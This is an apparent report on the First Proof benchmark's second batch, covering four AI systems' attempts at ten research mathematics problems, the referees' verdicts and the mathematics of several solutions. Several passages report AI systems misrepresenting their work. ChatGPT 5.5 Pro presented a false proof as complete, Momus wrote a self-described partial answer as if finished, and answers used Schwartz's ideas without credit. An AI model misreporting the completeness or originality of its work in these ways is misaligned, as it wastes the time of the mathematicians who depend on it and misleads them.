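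A proof could receive the top verdict, essentially flawless, and still be hard to read. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both received that verdict on Problem 6. One referee found Moonshot's technical arguments so tangled and unmotivated that the proof was hard to check line by line. Another described ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof as the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

Some of the writing was good. The referees thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 1 had the best exposition of the four, perhaps slightly better than a typical human paper, even though it left out Turetsky. One referee called ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 7 "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician".

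All this made the grading slow and unpleasant. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them, and Williams described the job to Scientific American as "painful" and "thankless". Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking the answers one of the batch's main findings. Checking is harder still for a mathematician who asks a system for a lemma outside their own field, because they have less knowledge than the referees and no panel of colleagues. The editors thought, for example, that a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error on Problem 5.

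### Correctness and scholarship

There is a good case for the floor, because First Proof was testing whether AI systems could prove research-level statements, and a proof can be correct without references. Adding a citation to Schwartz is much easier than repairing a false lemma. The rule also prevents a correct proof from failing on style, so the score depends less on who referees it. Referees disagreed about style on Problem 7, where some thought that ProofCouncil's answer was closest to how mathematicians write, while others preferred ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's.

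But the rule can make a pass sound better than it is. A reader who hadn't seen Schwartz's paper might credit ProofCouncil with his ideas. OpenAI's own prompt asked for scholarship as well as rigour, so its entry did only part of what it was asked to do.

Correctness is also hard to separate completely from exposition. Referees can only certify what they can follow, and the harder a proof is to read, the more likely they are to miss a mistake. The rule partly accounts for this by requiring a proof to be comprehensible, but the answers that passed ranged from something much like a journal article to something that took hours to decode.

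On balance, the editors set a reasonable standard for a test of whether AI can find proofs. It would have been odd to record Problem 2 as unsolved by ProofCouncil because its answer was discourteous to Schwartz. But a single verdict combined too much information, and a count of solved problems leaves most of it out. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a later paper that tests language models on randomly chosen conjectures, sensibly reports the passes and the plagiarism concerns together. First Proof changed its method for the next round, in October, when referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch*, 2026).

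## Which problems did each system solve?

ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the same five, and Momus solved one. Between them, the four systems solved seven. The table gives the editors' verdict on each submission, with passes in bold.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | Reject |
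| 2. Discrete geometry | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | **Minor revisions** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic partial differential equations | **Essentially flawless** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No submission | **Essentially flawless** | **Essentially flawless** | Reject |
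| 7. Combinatorial topology | **Essentially flawless** | **Minor revisions** | **Essentially flawless** | **Minor revisions** |
| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major revisions | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | **Minor revisions** | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Reject | Major revisions | Reject |

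These are the final decisions that Abouzaid and colleagues state in writing for each submission. The coloured chart in their report shows what each referee recommended, not the final decisions, so one answer can have two or three marks. Moskowitz's article includes that chart and a simpler one of the overall grades.

### Totals by system

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Solved |
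|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| All four | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 |

The editors passed 17 of the 39 submissions, or 44%. Momus received almost half of the rejections, while the other three systems together had 16 of their 29 submissions passed, or 55%. The editors put very few answers in the major-revisions category, so most failures were outright rejections.

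**ProofCouncil** solved Problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and Schmitt and colleagues give the same list. Its total would be seven if it were credited with Problem 6, on which OpenAI API errors left it with no answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil settled this for only some probabilities, but the human solution is also partial. Its closest rejection was on Problem 8, where the referees debated asking for major revisions instead, which would also have counted as a fail.

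**Moonshot** solved Problems 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9. It also got major revisions on Problem 8, the best verdict any system received there.

**ChatGPT 5.5 Pro** solved the same five problems as Moonshot. Its major-revisions verdict was on Problem 10, where one referee rated the answer between major revisions and rejection.

The editors' verdicts give ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a total of five. First Proof announced in October that OpenAI's model had answered seven problems correctly, two more than in the previous batch, which also implies five. Some accounts give a lower total. Scientific American reported "four to five", and Schmitt and colleagues report four out of nine because they leave Problem 6 out of their comparison.

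**Momus** solved only Problem 7, which every other system also solved. On four of the ten problems (1, 5, 7 and 8), the solver must work out whether the answer is yes or no. Momus tried to prove the wrong answer on two of them, Problems 1 and 8. The editors don't describe any other system doing that. Momus described its solutions to Problems 2, 5 and 9 as partial, although most of its answer to Problem 9 reads as if the solution were complete. The Momus team reported technical faults, so it is hard to know how much the system's design contributed to these results.

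### How firm the passes are

A total of five or six could be unreliable if several passes had depended on one lenient referee. Scientific American gave the scores as ranges because some answers were borderline.

The totals seem fairly firm, because the editors' summaries don't describe any submission that one referee would have passed and another would have failed. Referees disagreed over which of the two passing grades to give ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, and over which of the two failing grades to give its answer to Problem 8.

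ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 2 probably came closest to being a borderline pass. The referees chose not to downgrade it for its incorrect citation. A stricter decision would have reduced the model's total to four, which may be where the "four to five" came from.

### How many systems solved each problem

Problem 7 was the only one that all four systems solved. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved Problems 1, 2 and 9. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also solved Problem 6, and only ProofCouncil solved Problems 3 and 5. No system solved Problems 4, 8 or 10. The editors rejected every answer to Problem 4, while Problems 8 and 10 each had at least one answer that received a verdict of major revisions.

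The four systems solved seven problems between them. *From Solvers to Research (2026)*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, gives the same combined total. The survey discloses that nine of its authors helped develop or lead Moonshot. Scientific American put the total at "six to seven", but the range is unnecessary because Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both solved Problem 6, so that problem counts however one judges ProofCouncil's result.

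The four systems together solved seven problems. ProofCouncil solved six of them, and the other was Problem 6, on which ProofCouncil had an API failure. The other three systems solved none of the problems that ProofCouncil tried and failed to solve.

Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the same five problems. Two systems that each solved five of the ten at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of matching exactly. These two share a base model, so it is natural that the same problems would be hard for both. Among the problems neither solved, Moonshot got closer on Problem 8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got closer on Problem 10.

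How long a problem had taken its human authors was a poor guide to whether the systems would solve it. Problem 6 had taken the longest, yet two systems passed it, both with the top verdict. No system solved Problem 8, which its authors had thought a graduate student could solve. Problem 7, the quickest for its authors, did fit the expectation that problems quicker for humans would be easier for the systems.

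The estimates are rough, and months of human work can include false starts or time spent on a larger question. Even so, the six problems ProofCouncil solved do not appear to be the six easiest by human standards.

Later runs on the same problems produced a similar pattern. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the June results with those of four other configurations, called Plain, Codex, Danus and Ansatz. Ansatz is the team's own harness, and several of its developers had worked on Moonshot.

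All four configurations passed Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, the same problems that three of the June systems had all solved. Plain passed no others. Codex and Danus also passed Problems 5 and 6, and Danus passed Problem 8 as well. Ansatz passed all ten, although its answer to Problem 3 was again only partial.

Those totals are not comparable with the June scores, because an AI verifier, rather than a panel of expert referees, accepted Ansatz's nine full solutions. Jiang and colleagues also say that the results include continued searches, whereas First Proof allowed each system only 24 hours. The problems were still solved in roughly the same order, which suggests that Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9 were the most accessible to AI systems of this kind.

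### Who came second?

ProofCouncil solved the most problems, and Castelvecchi, Scientific American and Moskowitz all put it first. On the nine problems where both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had an answer graded, ProofCouncil got better verdicts on Problems 3 and 5 and the same verdict on the other seven. Moonshot got a better verdict than ProofCouncil only on Problem 8. If only essentially flawless proofs are counted, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tie with two each.

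Second place is less clear. Castelvecchi, writing in *Nature*, ranked Moonshot second and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro third without explaining why. Each solved five problems, or six if solutions needing major revisions are counted.

The verdicts slightly favor ChatGPT 5.5 Pro over Moonshot, although *Nature* ranked Moonshot higher. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had two essentially flawless proofs and three that needed minor revisions, while Moonshot had one essentially flawless proof and four that needed minor revisions. Their other totals are identical. Any scoring scheme based only on the four verdicts therefore puts ChatGPT 5.5 Pro second if it gives more credit for an essentially flawless proof than for one that needs minor revisions.

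That advantage is due to Problem 7, where Moonshot's argument was correct but far too long and badly written. It is some evidence of which answer a mathematician would prefer to read, but very little evidence of which system is better at finding proofs.

There are at least two ways to get *Nature*'s ranking. One is to exclude ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 because it came from a separate retry, which leaves ChatGPT with four problems and Moonshot with five. But First Proof accepted that answer, and the editors counted it like any other in their verdict.

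The other way is to penalise wrong answers. A false proof presented as complete can waste hours of a mathematician's time, while an answer with an acknowledged gap at least lets the reader know where to look. First Proof took account of this in its third batch. According to *From Solvers to Research*, incorrect solutions could receive negative scores for correctness, whereas blank answers and acknowledged partial results received zero.

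A simple version of that rule gives a system one point for each problem solved, subtracts one for each rejected answer that didn't include a statement that it was incomplete, and gives zero for everything else. Going by the editors' summaries, at least five of the 19 rejected answers included such a statement: ProofCouncil's on Problem 4, Moonshot's on Problem 5, and Momus's on Problems 2, 5 and 9. The summaries mention no such statement in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's four rejected answers, and they note that its answer to Problem 5 was presented as a complete and unconditional proof.

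| What counts | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Solved | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Solved, without the retry on Problem 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Major revisions or better | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Solved, minus rejected answers with no admission | 5 | 2 | 1 | −5 |

Moonshot comes second on the last count by only one point, which depends on its admission on Problem 5. The count is also a little unfair to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because nobody had announced a penalty for wrong answers in June and OpenAI had instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof.

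*Nature*'s order also matches the labels A to D in the official report. Abouzaid and colleagues assigned those labels in the order that the teams' participation was confirmed, so the labels don't reflect performance. The match may be a coincidence, but a reader who sees the systems listed from A to D could easily take the list for a ranking. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tied for second place in the number of problems solved, the measure that First Proof emphasised.

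## What did the systems prove on the five problems that more than one of them solved?

Fifteen of the 17 passing answers were on Problems 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9. Some of these proofs closely follow an argument that a mathematician had already found. Others contain constructions or formulas that were new to the specialists who refereed them.

ProofCouncil finished four of the five problems quickly, but API errors stopped it from solving the fifth, Problem 6. It generated less than half a million tokens on each of the four, compared with at least 1.6 million on every other problem it answered. Schmitt and colleagues also report that it used its compute agent most on the five problems outside this group. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved all five problems in the group with one query each, so GPT-5.5 Pro probably didn't need much help with them.

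### Problem 1: automorphisms with no common description

In logic, a *structure* is a collection of objects with relations or operations on them, such as the rational numbers with addition. An *automorphism* is a rearrangement of the objects that preserves all those relations and operations. Doubling every rational number is an automorphism of the rationals under addition, because doubling two numbers and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then doubling the sum.

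Kalociński and Slaman asked whether a structure can have automorphisms that are all computable but have no common description. To compute with an infinite structure, a logician first labels its objects with the natural numbers, which gives a *representation* of it. The problem asks for a structure with a computable representation and two further properties:

- There is a fixed set of numbers *C* such that, in every representation of the structure, a program can calculate any given automorphism by looking up facts about that representation and about *C*.
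- For every finite list of objects, there is an automorphism that no family of *existential formulas* can define from the objects on the list and their images.

An existential formula says that there are objects satisfying certain conditions. If it is true, a search will eventually confirm it.

The rationals under addition have the first property but not the second. Each of their automorphisms multiplies every number by a fixed nonzero rational, so where it sends 1 determines where it sends everything else. For example, an automorphism that sends 1 to 5 must send 2/3 to 10/3, because three copies of 2/3 add up to two copies of 1. The same method works for every automorphism, and the list of objects contains only 1.

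The answer to the problem is yes. Kalociński and Slaman's example is what they call a "remix" of the rationals under addition, and it took them several days to find. Each automorphism can be described using some finite list, but no single list works for all of them. Their proof has a geometric motivation, and they describe the checking as elementary once the pattern of the argument is in place. It avoids *diagonalisation*, a more standard approach that goes through all the possible lists and builds the structure so that each one fails in turn.

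ProofCouncil's proof used ideas very similar to theirs. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave proofs that resembled each other and used a technique close to Turetsky's. Csima and Rossegger explain the technique in *Degrees of categoricity and treeable degrees* (2022). It starts with a tree, a branching diagram of finite sequences, and builds a structure whose automorphisms correspond to infinite paths through the tree. For example, if the tree has exactly one infinite path, the structure has exactly one automorphism besides the trivial one, which leaves everything in place. Logicians who want a structure with particular automorphisms can therefore try to design a tree with suitable paths, which is often easier.

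One referee had this literature in mind when estimating that a suitable expert could solve the problem in a few hours. The problem may have been easier for the systems than for its authors because a ready-made tool was available. But the tool doesn't explain ProofCouncil's proof, which came from the same base model and was closer to the authors' approach.

Momus tried to prove that no such structure exists. That statement is false, so the proof could not have been repaired. Momus spent most of its answer verifying an unnecessary hypothesis that it had added.

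### Problem 2: the shortest Möbius band

A Möbius band is easy to make from a long, narrow strip of paper, but a short, wide strip won't bend far enough for the half twist. In *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band*, Schwartz (2023) proved that a strip of width 1 must be longer than √3 (about 1.73) to form a smooth band without stretching or passing through itself. Halpern and Weaver had conjectured this in 1977. People already knew how to make bands with lengths as close to √3 as they liked, so the bound can't be improved.

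The limiting shape is the *triangular Möbius band*, a strip of length √3 folded flat into an equilateral triangle. In *On Nearly Optimal Paper Moebius Bands*, Schwartz (2024) recalls his earlier result that smooth bands must approach this shape as their lengths approach √3. The triangular band doesn't count as a smooth band because it has sharp creases and its layers touch.

For First Proof, Schwartz replaced smooth paper with flat triangles that can change shape. The new problem starts with an infinite strip of width 1 and a motion that slides it by a distance β while flipping it top to bottom. Gluing each point to its image under this motion turns the strip into a Möbius band of length β. The solver divides the strip into triangles whose corners all lie on its edges, in a pattern that the motion preserves. Each triangle has one side along an edge of the strip and two sides crossing the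 strip.

A *squeeze map* places a triangle in three-dimensional space, keeping it flat but shortening the side along the edge and lengthening the two crossing sides. The number β is *realized* if some continuous map of the whole strip into space squeezes every triangle and sends two points to the same place exactly when they represent the same point of the band. The problem was to prove that √3 is the infimum of the realized numbers, meaning that no realized number is below √3 but some are arbitrarily close to it.

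The proof that β can't be smaller uses two straight segments, *A* and *B*, that cross the strip. Their images in space lie in the same plane, at right angles, without crossing. Schwartz calls this a *T-pattern*. He shows that one exists using a variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a topological result which implies, for example, that at any moment some pair of opposite points on the Earth has the same temperature and pressure. The half twist matters here because it swaps the ends of a segment that travels once around the band.

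The rest is plane geometry. Suppose the two ends of *A* are offset by a distance *t* along the strip, so *A* has length √(1 + *t*²). Cutting the band along *A* gives a trapezoid. Because of the flip, its two sides along the edges of the strip have lengths β + *t* and β − *t*.

In space, each of these two sides becomes a curve joining the two ends of the image of *A*. The segment *B* runs from one side to the other, so each curve passes through one end of its image. *B* is at least 1 long, since it crosses the strip, and the map makes it longer. After swapping the names of the two segments if necessary, the image of *B* lies entirely on one side of the line through the image of *A*. Its far end is therefore at least 1 away from that line. A curve that goes out to this point and back has length at least √(5 + *t*²), by Pythagoras. The other curve must be at least as long as *A*. Since the map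 shortens the edges of the strip, this gives two inequalities:

β + *t* ≥ √(5 + *t*²)

β − *t* ≥ √(1 + *t*²)

(If the curves are the other way round, *t* is negative.) So β is at least as large as both √(5 + *t*²) − *t* and √(1 + *t*²) + *t*. As *t* increases, the first expression falls and the second rises. They meet at *t* = 1/√3, where both equal √3, so β is at least √3.

For real paper, the lengths stay the same. Schwartz's new rules change them only in directions that help the inequalities, so this last calculation carries over almost unchanged. But the new maps don't have to preserve distances even within a triangle, so the original theorem doesn't apply directly and the solver still has to find a T-pattern for them.

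ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all adapted Schwartz's argument to the new maps. Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, on the original conjecture, but he expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly. The systems' work on this half of the problem was therefore much closer to the graduate student's task than to the original discovery. Abouzaid and colleagues use this success as their main example of AI systems doing best when a problem resembles something already in the literature.

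The systems differed more on the other half, which was to construct bands with lengths just above √3. Schwartz did this by slightly altering the triangular Möbius band. ProofCouncil found a construction with six triangles that surprised the referees, who had to work it out without figures but were impressed once they understood it.

Moonshot instead started from a band described by Sadowsky in 1930 and approximated it with flat pieces. This approach works, but the referees found it inelegant, with long calculations and little explanation of why they came out right. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used the same strategy and explained it slightly better. ProofCouncil's construction is the most original part of the three answers.

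Momus also recognised that Schwartz's theorem was relevant, but applied it as if it already covered every band made of straight segments, which is essentially what the problem asked the systems to prove. Momus only vaguely sketched its construction for the second half.

### Problem 6: a lattice element that can't split

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in space, such as the points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. The grid can also be slanted or have more dimensions. Adding two lattice points as vectors gives another lattice point. Greene and McCoy's problem is about lattices built from *trees*, which are networks of points and connecting lines with no closed loops. The points of a tree are its *vertices*, and the *degree* of a vertex is the number of lines that meet there.

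Each vertex has a whole-number *weight*. The lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of the vertices, with a product defined as follows:

- the product of a vertex with itself is its weight;
- the product of two neighbouring vertices is −1;
- the product of any other two vertices is 0.

An element's *norm* is its product with itself. If every nonzero element has a positive norm, the lattice is *positive definite*, and the product works like the dot product of vectors.

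An element *u* is *reducible* if *u* = *a* + *b* for some nonzero elements *a* and *b* with *a* · *b* ≥ 0, meaning that the angle between *a* and *b* is at most 90 degrees. Otherwise *u* is *irreducible*. The problem is to prove that if a positive definite tree lattice has exactly one "bad" vertex, meaning one whose weight is less than its degree, then at least one vertex of the tree is irreducible.

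A small example is a star with a central vertex joined to three leaves, all with weight 2. The centre is bad, because it has weight 2 and degree 3. If *x* is the coefficient of the centre and *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the coefficients of the leaves, the norm of the combination is

2*x*² + 2*y*₁² + 2*y*₂² + 2*y*₃² − 2*x*(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃).

This norm is always even, and completing the square shows that it is positive unless all four coefficients are zero, so every nonzero element has norm at least 2. If a vertex *u* split into *a* and *b*, its norm would be the norm of *a* plus the norm of *b* plus 2*a* · *b*, which is at least 4. But each vertex has norm 2, so none splits.

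The bad vertex can be reducible in other trees. Suppose the leaves have weights 1, 3 and 3 instead. The lattice is still positive definite, but the centre *c* now splits as (*c* + *v*) + (−*v*), where *v* is the leaf of weight 1, because the product of the two parts is 1 − 1 = 0. The leaf *v* is irreducible because its norm is 1 and any vector that splits has norm at least 2.

These examples show the two cases in Greene and McCoy's proof: either the bad vertex is irreducible or the tree has a leaf of weight 1. They use the *dual lattice*, the set of vectors in the surrounding space whose product with every lattice element is a whole number. It contains the original lattice and is often larger. Their argument has three main steps:

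1. If the bad vertex splits, then one of several associated dual vectors either splits as well or belongs to the original lattice.
2. The dual vectors can't split. The proof of this depends on the shape of the tree and on an estimate of lengths that goes back to Kirchhoff.
3. None of them can belong to the original lattice unless the tree has a leaf of weight 1.

The problem came from a conjecture that Neumann and Zagier made in 1985 while studying three-dimensional spaces. They conjectured that a tree always has a vertex of weight 1 if its lattice is the ordinary grid of whole-number points in some dimension, possibly described in an unfamiliar way. Showing that such a tree has an irreducible vertex would prove this, because every irreducible element of the ordinary grid has norm 1.

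Greene and McCoy proved a special case of the conjecture in 2020 and strengthened their result to the First Proof version in 2023. The work took four to five months in all. They thought there was little literature for a system to draw on. The closest paper, by Issa and McCoy, used a very different argument.

Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both produced complete proofs, and the referees found no mathematical errors in either. ChatGPT's proof followed the same general strategy as the human proof.

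Momus set out the definitions, divided the problem into cases and solved an easy one. It made no progress on the main difficulty and finished with an unjustified claim. The referees found no mathematical errors before that claim, but the answer proved very little.

Soon after Greene and McCoy submitted their result to First Proof, Ahmad Issa told them that he had used AI to prove a much more general one. In *Tree Lattices and the Neumann-Zagier conjecture*, Greene, Issa and McCoy (2026) showed that every positive definite tree lattice has an irreducible vertex, however many bad vertices the tree has. This settled the conjecture. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 produced the initial proof.

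The three mathematicians then figured out how the AI proof worked and simplified it. The proof used the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, to choose a vertex. They first thought this step was brilliant but later decided it was a distraction. The other main idea, an induction from small branches of the tree up to the whole tree, turned out to be essential, though they replaced the AI's opaque statement of it with a clearer one.

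Their final theorem also gives a rule for choosing the vertex. Each vertex has a dual vector whose product with that vertex is 1 and with every other vertex is 0. The vertex with the longest dual vector is always irreducible. In the star whose weights are all 2, that vertex is the centre, whose dual vector has norm 2, compared with 1 for each leaf. In the star with leaves of weights 1, 3 and 3, it is the leaf of weight 1, whose dual vector has norm 4, compared with 3 for the centre.

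Issa chose the target, and Greene and colleagues don't say how much guidance he gave the models, so his proof wasn't a test of autonomous AI. Still, one of the models that had solved the benchmark problem helped to prove the general theorem, which two specialists had been unable to prove. The referees had found the June proofs poorly explained. Similarly, the AI later found a correct argument for the general theorem, but people had to work out which parts mattered.

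### Problem 7: a space with a hole in it

A space is *contractible* if it can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. A solid disc is contractible, but the surface of a sphere isn't, because it surrounds a hole. Sarkar's problem is to determine whether all the spaces in a newly defined family are contractible.

Each space comes from a word made of letters and their inverses. The word has to cancel completely. For example, if *A* is the inverse of *a* and *B* is the inverse of *b*, then *abBA* cancels because *bB* disappears and then *aA* does. The word also can't contain a letter, its inverse and the same letter again in a row, such as *aAa*.

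The next step is to write the word along a horizontal line and join its letters in pairs with arcs above the line. The arcs can cross, but a path that follows the boundary of a region between them, switching from one arc to the other at each crossing, must start at a letter and end at its inverse.

These drawings are the building blocks of the space, which Sarkar calls *F*_w. A drawing with no crossings gives a point, one with a single crossing gives an edge, one with two gives a square, and so on in higher dimensions. There are two ways to undo a crossing by reconnecting the four ends that meet there. For a drawing with one crossing, the two results are the endpoints of its edge. For a drawing with two, each way of undoing one crossing gives a side of its square.

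For example, the word *abBAbBabBA* has three drawings without crossings. One joins the first *a* to the first *A* and the second *a* to the second *A*. The other two join the first *a* to the second *A* and differ in how they pair the letters in between. The space *F*_w is a path with three points and two edges, so it is contractible.

Sarkar and his collaborators took about an hour to prove that *F*_w is always *simply connected*, which means every loop in it can shrink to a point. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove that it has no two-dimensional holes either. When they looked for a counterexample instead, they found one immediately. The surface of a sphere also has a two-dimensional hole, because the surface as a whole can't shrink to a point even though every loop on it can.

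All four systems correctly answered that *F*_w isn't always contractible, and each gave a counterexample, using words that differed only slightly. ProofCouncil proved the strongest result, that the space for its word is *homeomorphic* to the surface of a sphere, meaning one can be continuously deformed into the other without tearing or gluing. This identifies the space completely, and one referee thought most topologists would choose the same approach.

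ChatGPT 5.5 Pro instead used *homology*, a method for counting the holes of each dimension in a space. The proof was harder to check because there are several ways to calculate homology, and only the word "cellular" near the end indicated which one the model was using. Moonshot's long proof also relied on cellular homology, judging by the theorem it cited.

Momus showed that the *second Betti number*, which counts two-dimensional holes, is at least 1. A contractible space has no such holes, so this proves that the space is not contractible. The referees objected to the proof's notation, which most mathematicians would consider incorrect, and to its odd style. One called the phrase "structurally mandates" especially unnatural.

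This problem is a partial exception to the pattern in Problem 2, because there was no earlier proof to adapt. The definition of *F*_w appears to be new, although similar spaces exist in the literature, and Sarkar expected understanding it to be the main challenge. All four systems understood it. The rest was fairly easy, since a single word is enough to disprove the general claim and standard methods can show that its space has a hole. The systems also avoided the human authors' false start, or at least didn't submit it.

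### Problem 9: finding something for the numbers to count

Some numbers in algebra are known to be nonnegative whole numbers long before anyone knows what they count. Corteel and Lentfer asked for a *combinatorial interpretation* of one family of such numbers. This means finding, for each number in the family, a collection of exactly that many objects, such as arrangements of the numbers from 1 to *n*.

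The numbers come from the *coinvariant algebra*, which is built from polynomials in *m* sets of *n* variables. Some of these polynomials, such as the sum of the variables in one set, stay the same whenever the variables in every set are rearranged in the same way. Setting all such polynomials with no constant term equal to zero gives the coinvariant algebra.

The *Hilbert series* of this algebra gives the number of independent polynomials that remain in each degree. It can be written as a sum of *Schur polynomials*, a standard family of symmetric polynomials with one member for each *partition* λ. A partition is a list of whole numbers in decreasing order, usually drawn as rows of boxes. The coefficients *c*_λ(*n*) in the sum don't depend on *m*. The problem was to interpret these coefficients when λ is a *hook*, with *a* boxes in the first row and one box in each of *b* further rows.

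When *b* = 0, the coefficient is the number of ways to order the numbers from 1 to *n* with exactly *a* *inversions*, or pairs in which the larger number comes first. This answer was already known, and the models used for screening could give it too. For other hooks, Corteel and Lentfer used what they called a "trick" from Lentfer's doctoral work. They replaced several sets of ordinary variables with one ordinary set and one set of *anticommuting* variables, for which swapping two variables in a product changes its sign. The Hilbert series of the new algebra contains the same coefficients, but only for hooks.

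This helps because Rhoades and Wilson had already found a formula for the new Hilbert series. It counts *ordered set partitions*, which divide the numbers from 1 to *n* into blocks and put the blocks in order. An inversion is now a number together with a later block whose smallest member is less than that number. Let *N*(*a*, *b*) be the number of ordered set partitions with *n* − *b* blocks and *a* inversions, and let *c*(*a*, *b*) be the coefficient for the hook described above. For *b* ≥ 1, comparing the two formulas gives

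*N*(*a*, *b*) = *c*(*a*, *b*) + *c*(*a* + 1, *b* − 1).

When *b* = 0, the second term disappears. Repeated subtraction therefore gives every coefficient. For *n* = 3, for example, *c*(1, 1) = *N*(1, 1) − *c*(2, 0) = 3 − 2 = 1. This method gives the coefficients' values but doesn't show what they count, which still has to be worked out.

The last step cancels the negative terms using a pairing due to Sagan and Swanson. The pairing moves the largest number that can either leave its block or join the next one. A number can leave if it is the largest member of a block with several members, and it then forms a new block just before the old one. It can join the next block if it is alone in its own block and larger than everything in the next block. These two moves undo each other, so they pair ordered set partitions that have opposite signs in the subtraction.

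In the example with *n* = 3, three ordered set partitions have two blocks and one inversion: 2|13, 13|2 and 3|12. The subtraction removes two orderings, 2|3|1 and 3|1|2. Moving the number 3 turns 2|3|1 into 2|13, and 3|1|2 into 13|2. This leaves 3|12 unpaired, the one object that the coefficient counts.

*Universal Hilbert series coefficients of the superspace coinvariant ring* (Corteel and Lentfer, 2026) showed that, in general, *c*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ordered set partitions with *n* − *b* blocks and *a* inversions in which the number chosen by this rule is alone in its block and can join the next block.

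ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each found a correct interpretation, and all three differ from one another and from the human answer:

- **ProofCouncil** also counted certain ordered set partitions. The referees thought this was the nicest of the AI answers. They found it simpler than the human one, but more contrived.
- **Moonshot** counted pairs consisting of a permutation and a partition. The referees found this slightly unnatural because the two had no real connection. Parts of the proof were roundabout, and Moonshot seemed not to know of a paper by Rhoades and Wilson that would have simplified it.
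- **ChatGPT 5.5 Pro** counted triples made up of an ordered set partition and two whole numbers. The referees thought that one of the two numbers made the interpretation slightly unnatural.

The systems relied on earlier work. One of ChatGPT's lemmas, for instance, clearly used Lentfer's results, so the trick that Corteel and Lentfer had considered central was at least partly available in the literature. Even so, the three formulas are better evidence of originality than the answers to Problem 2, because none of them matches the human one. Corteel and Lentfer describe some of the AI solutions as "novel and substantially correct".

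Momus didn't find a formula. It suggested a strategy that might lead to one, but the steps were unclear and not properly connected. Some of its statements were meaningless, such as one about evaluating a "ring at a vector space". Its remark about one special case, at the end, was correct.

The referees' comments about naturalness matter more here than for most problems. Any nonnegative whole number counts something, so an interpretation is useful mainly if it reveals a pattern or makes further results easier to prove. Corteel and Lentfer used their interpretation to determine exactly which coefficients are zero. They also used a related argument about ordered set partitions to prove a conjecture that Sagan and Swanson published in 2024. ProofCouncil's formula might be simple enough for this kind of work, but the unrelated parts of Moonshot's formula and the extra number in ChatGPT's could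 make it harder.

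## How did ProofCouncil solve the two problems that no other system solved?

ProofCouncil gave a complete proof for Problem 5 that took a different approach from the human proof. It only partially answered Problem 3, but its results were correct and some were new. The problem's authors didn't have a full answer either.

### Problem 3: reaching the expected mark

Suppose a test is worth 1 mark, and the teacher can divide that mark among the questions in any way. A student gets each question right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and there is no partial credit, so the student's expected mark is *p*. Milojević and Sudakov asked for which values of *p* the student's chance of reaching the expected mark is at least *p*, however the teacher divides the mark.

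In symbols, the weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The *v*ᵢ are independent *Bernoulli(p) variables*, which equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The inequality is

Pr[*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ ≥ *p*] ≥ *p*.

If one question carries the whole mark, the student reaches the expected mark with probability exactly *p*, so no better bound is possible. The hard part is determining whether spreading the marks over several questions can make this probability smaller than *p*.

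For some values of *p* it can. Take *p* = 0.4 and three questions worth 1/3 each. One right answer gives a mark of 0.333, which is too low, so the student needs at least two. The probability of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. The same three questions work as a counterexample for every *p* between 1/3 and 1/2. The student's chance is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which falls short of *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), a positive number in this range.

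For *p* between 1/2 and 1, two questions worth 1/2 each are enough. One right answer gives only 0.5, so the student needs both, which happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.6, for example, this probability is 0.36.

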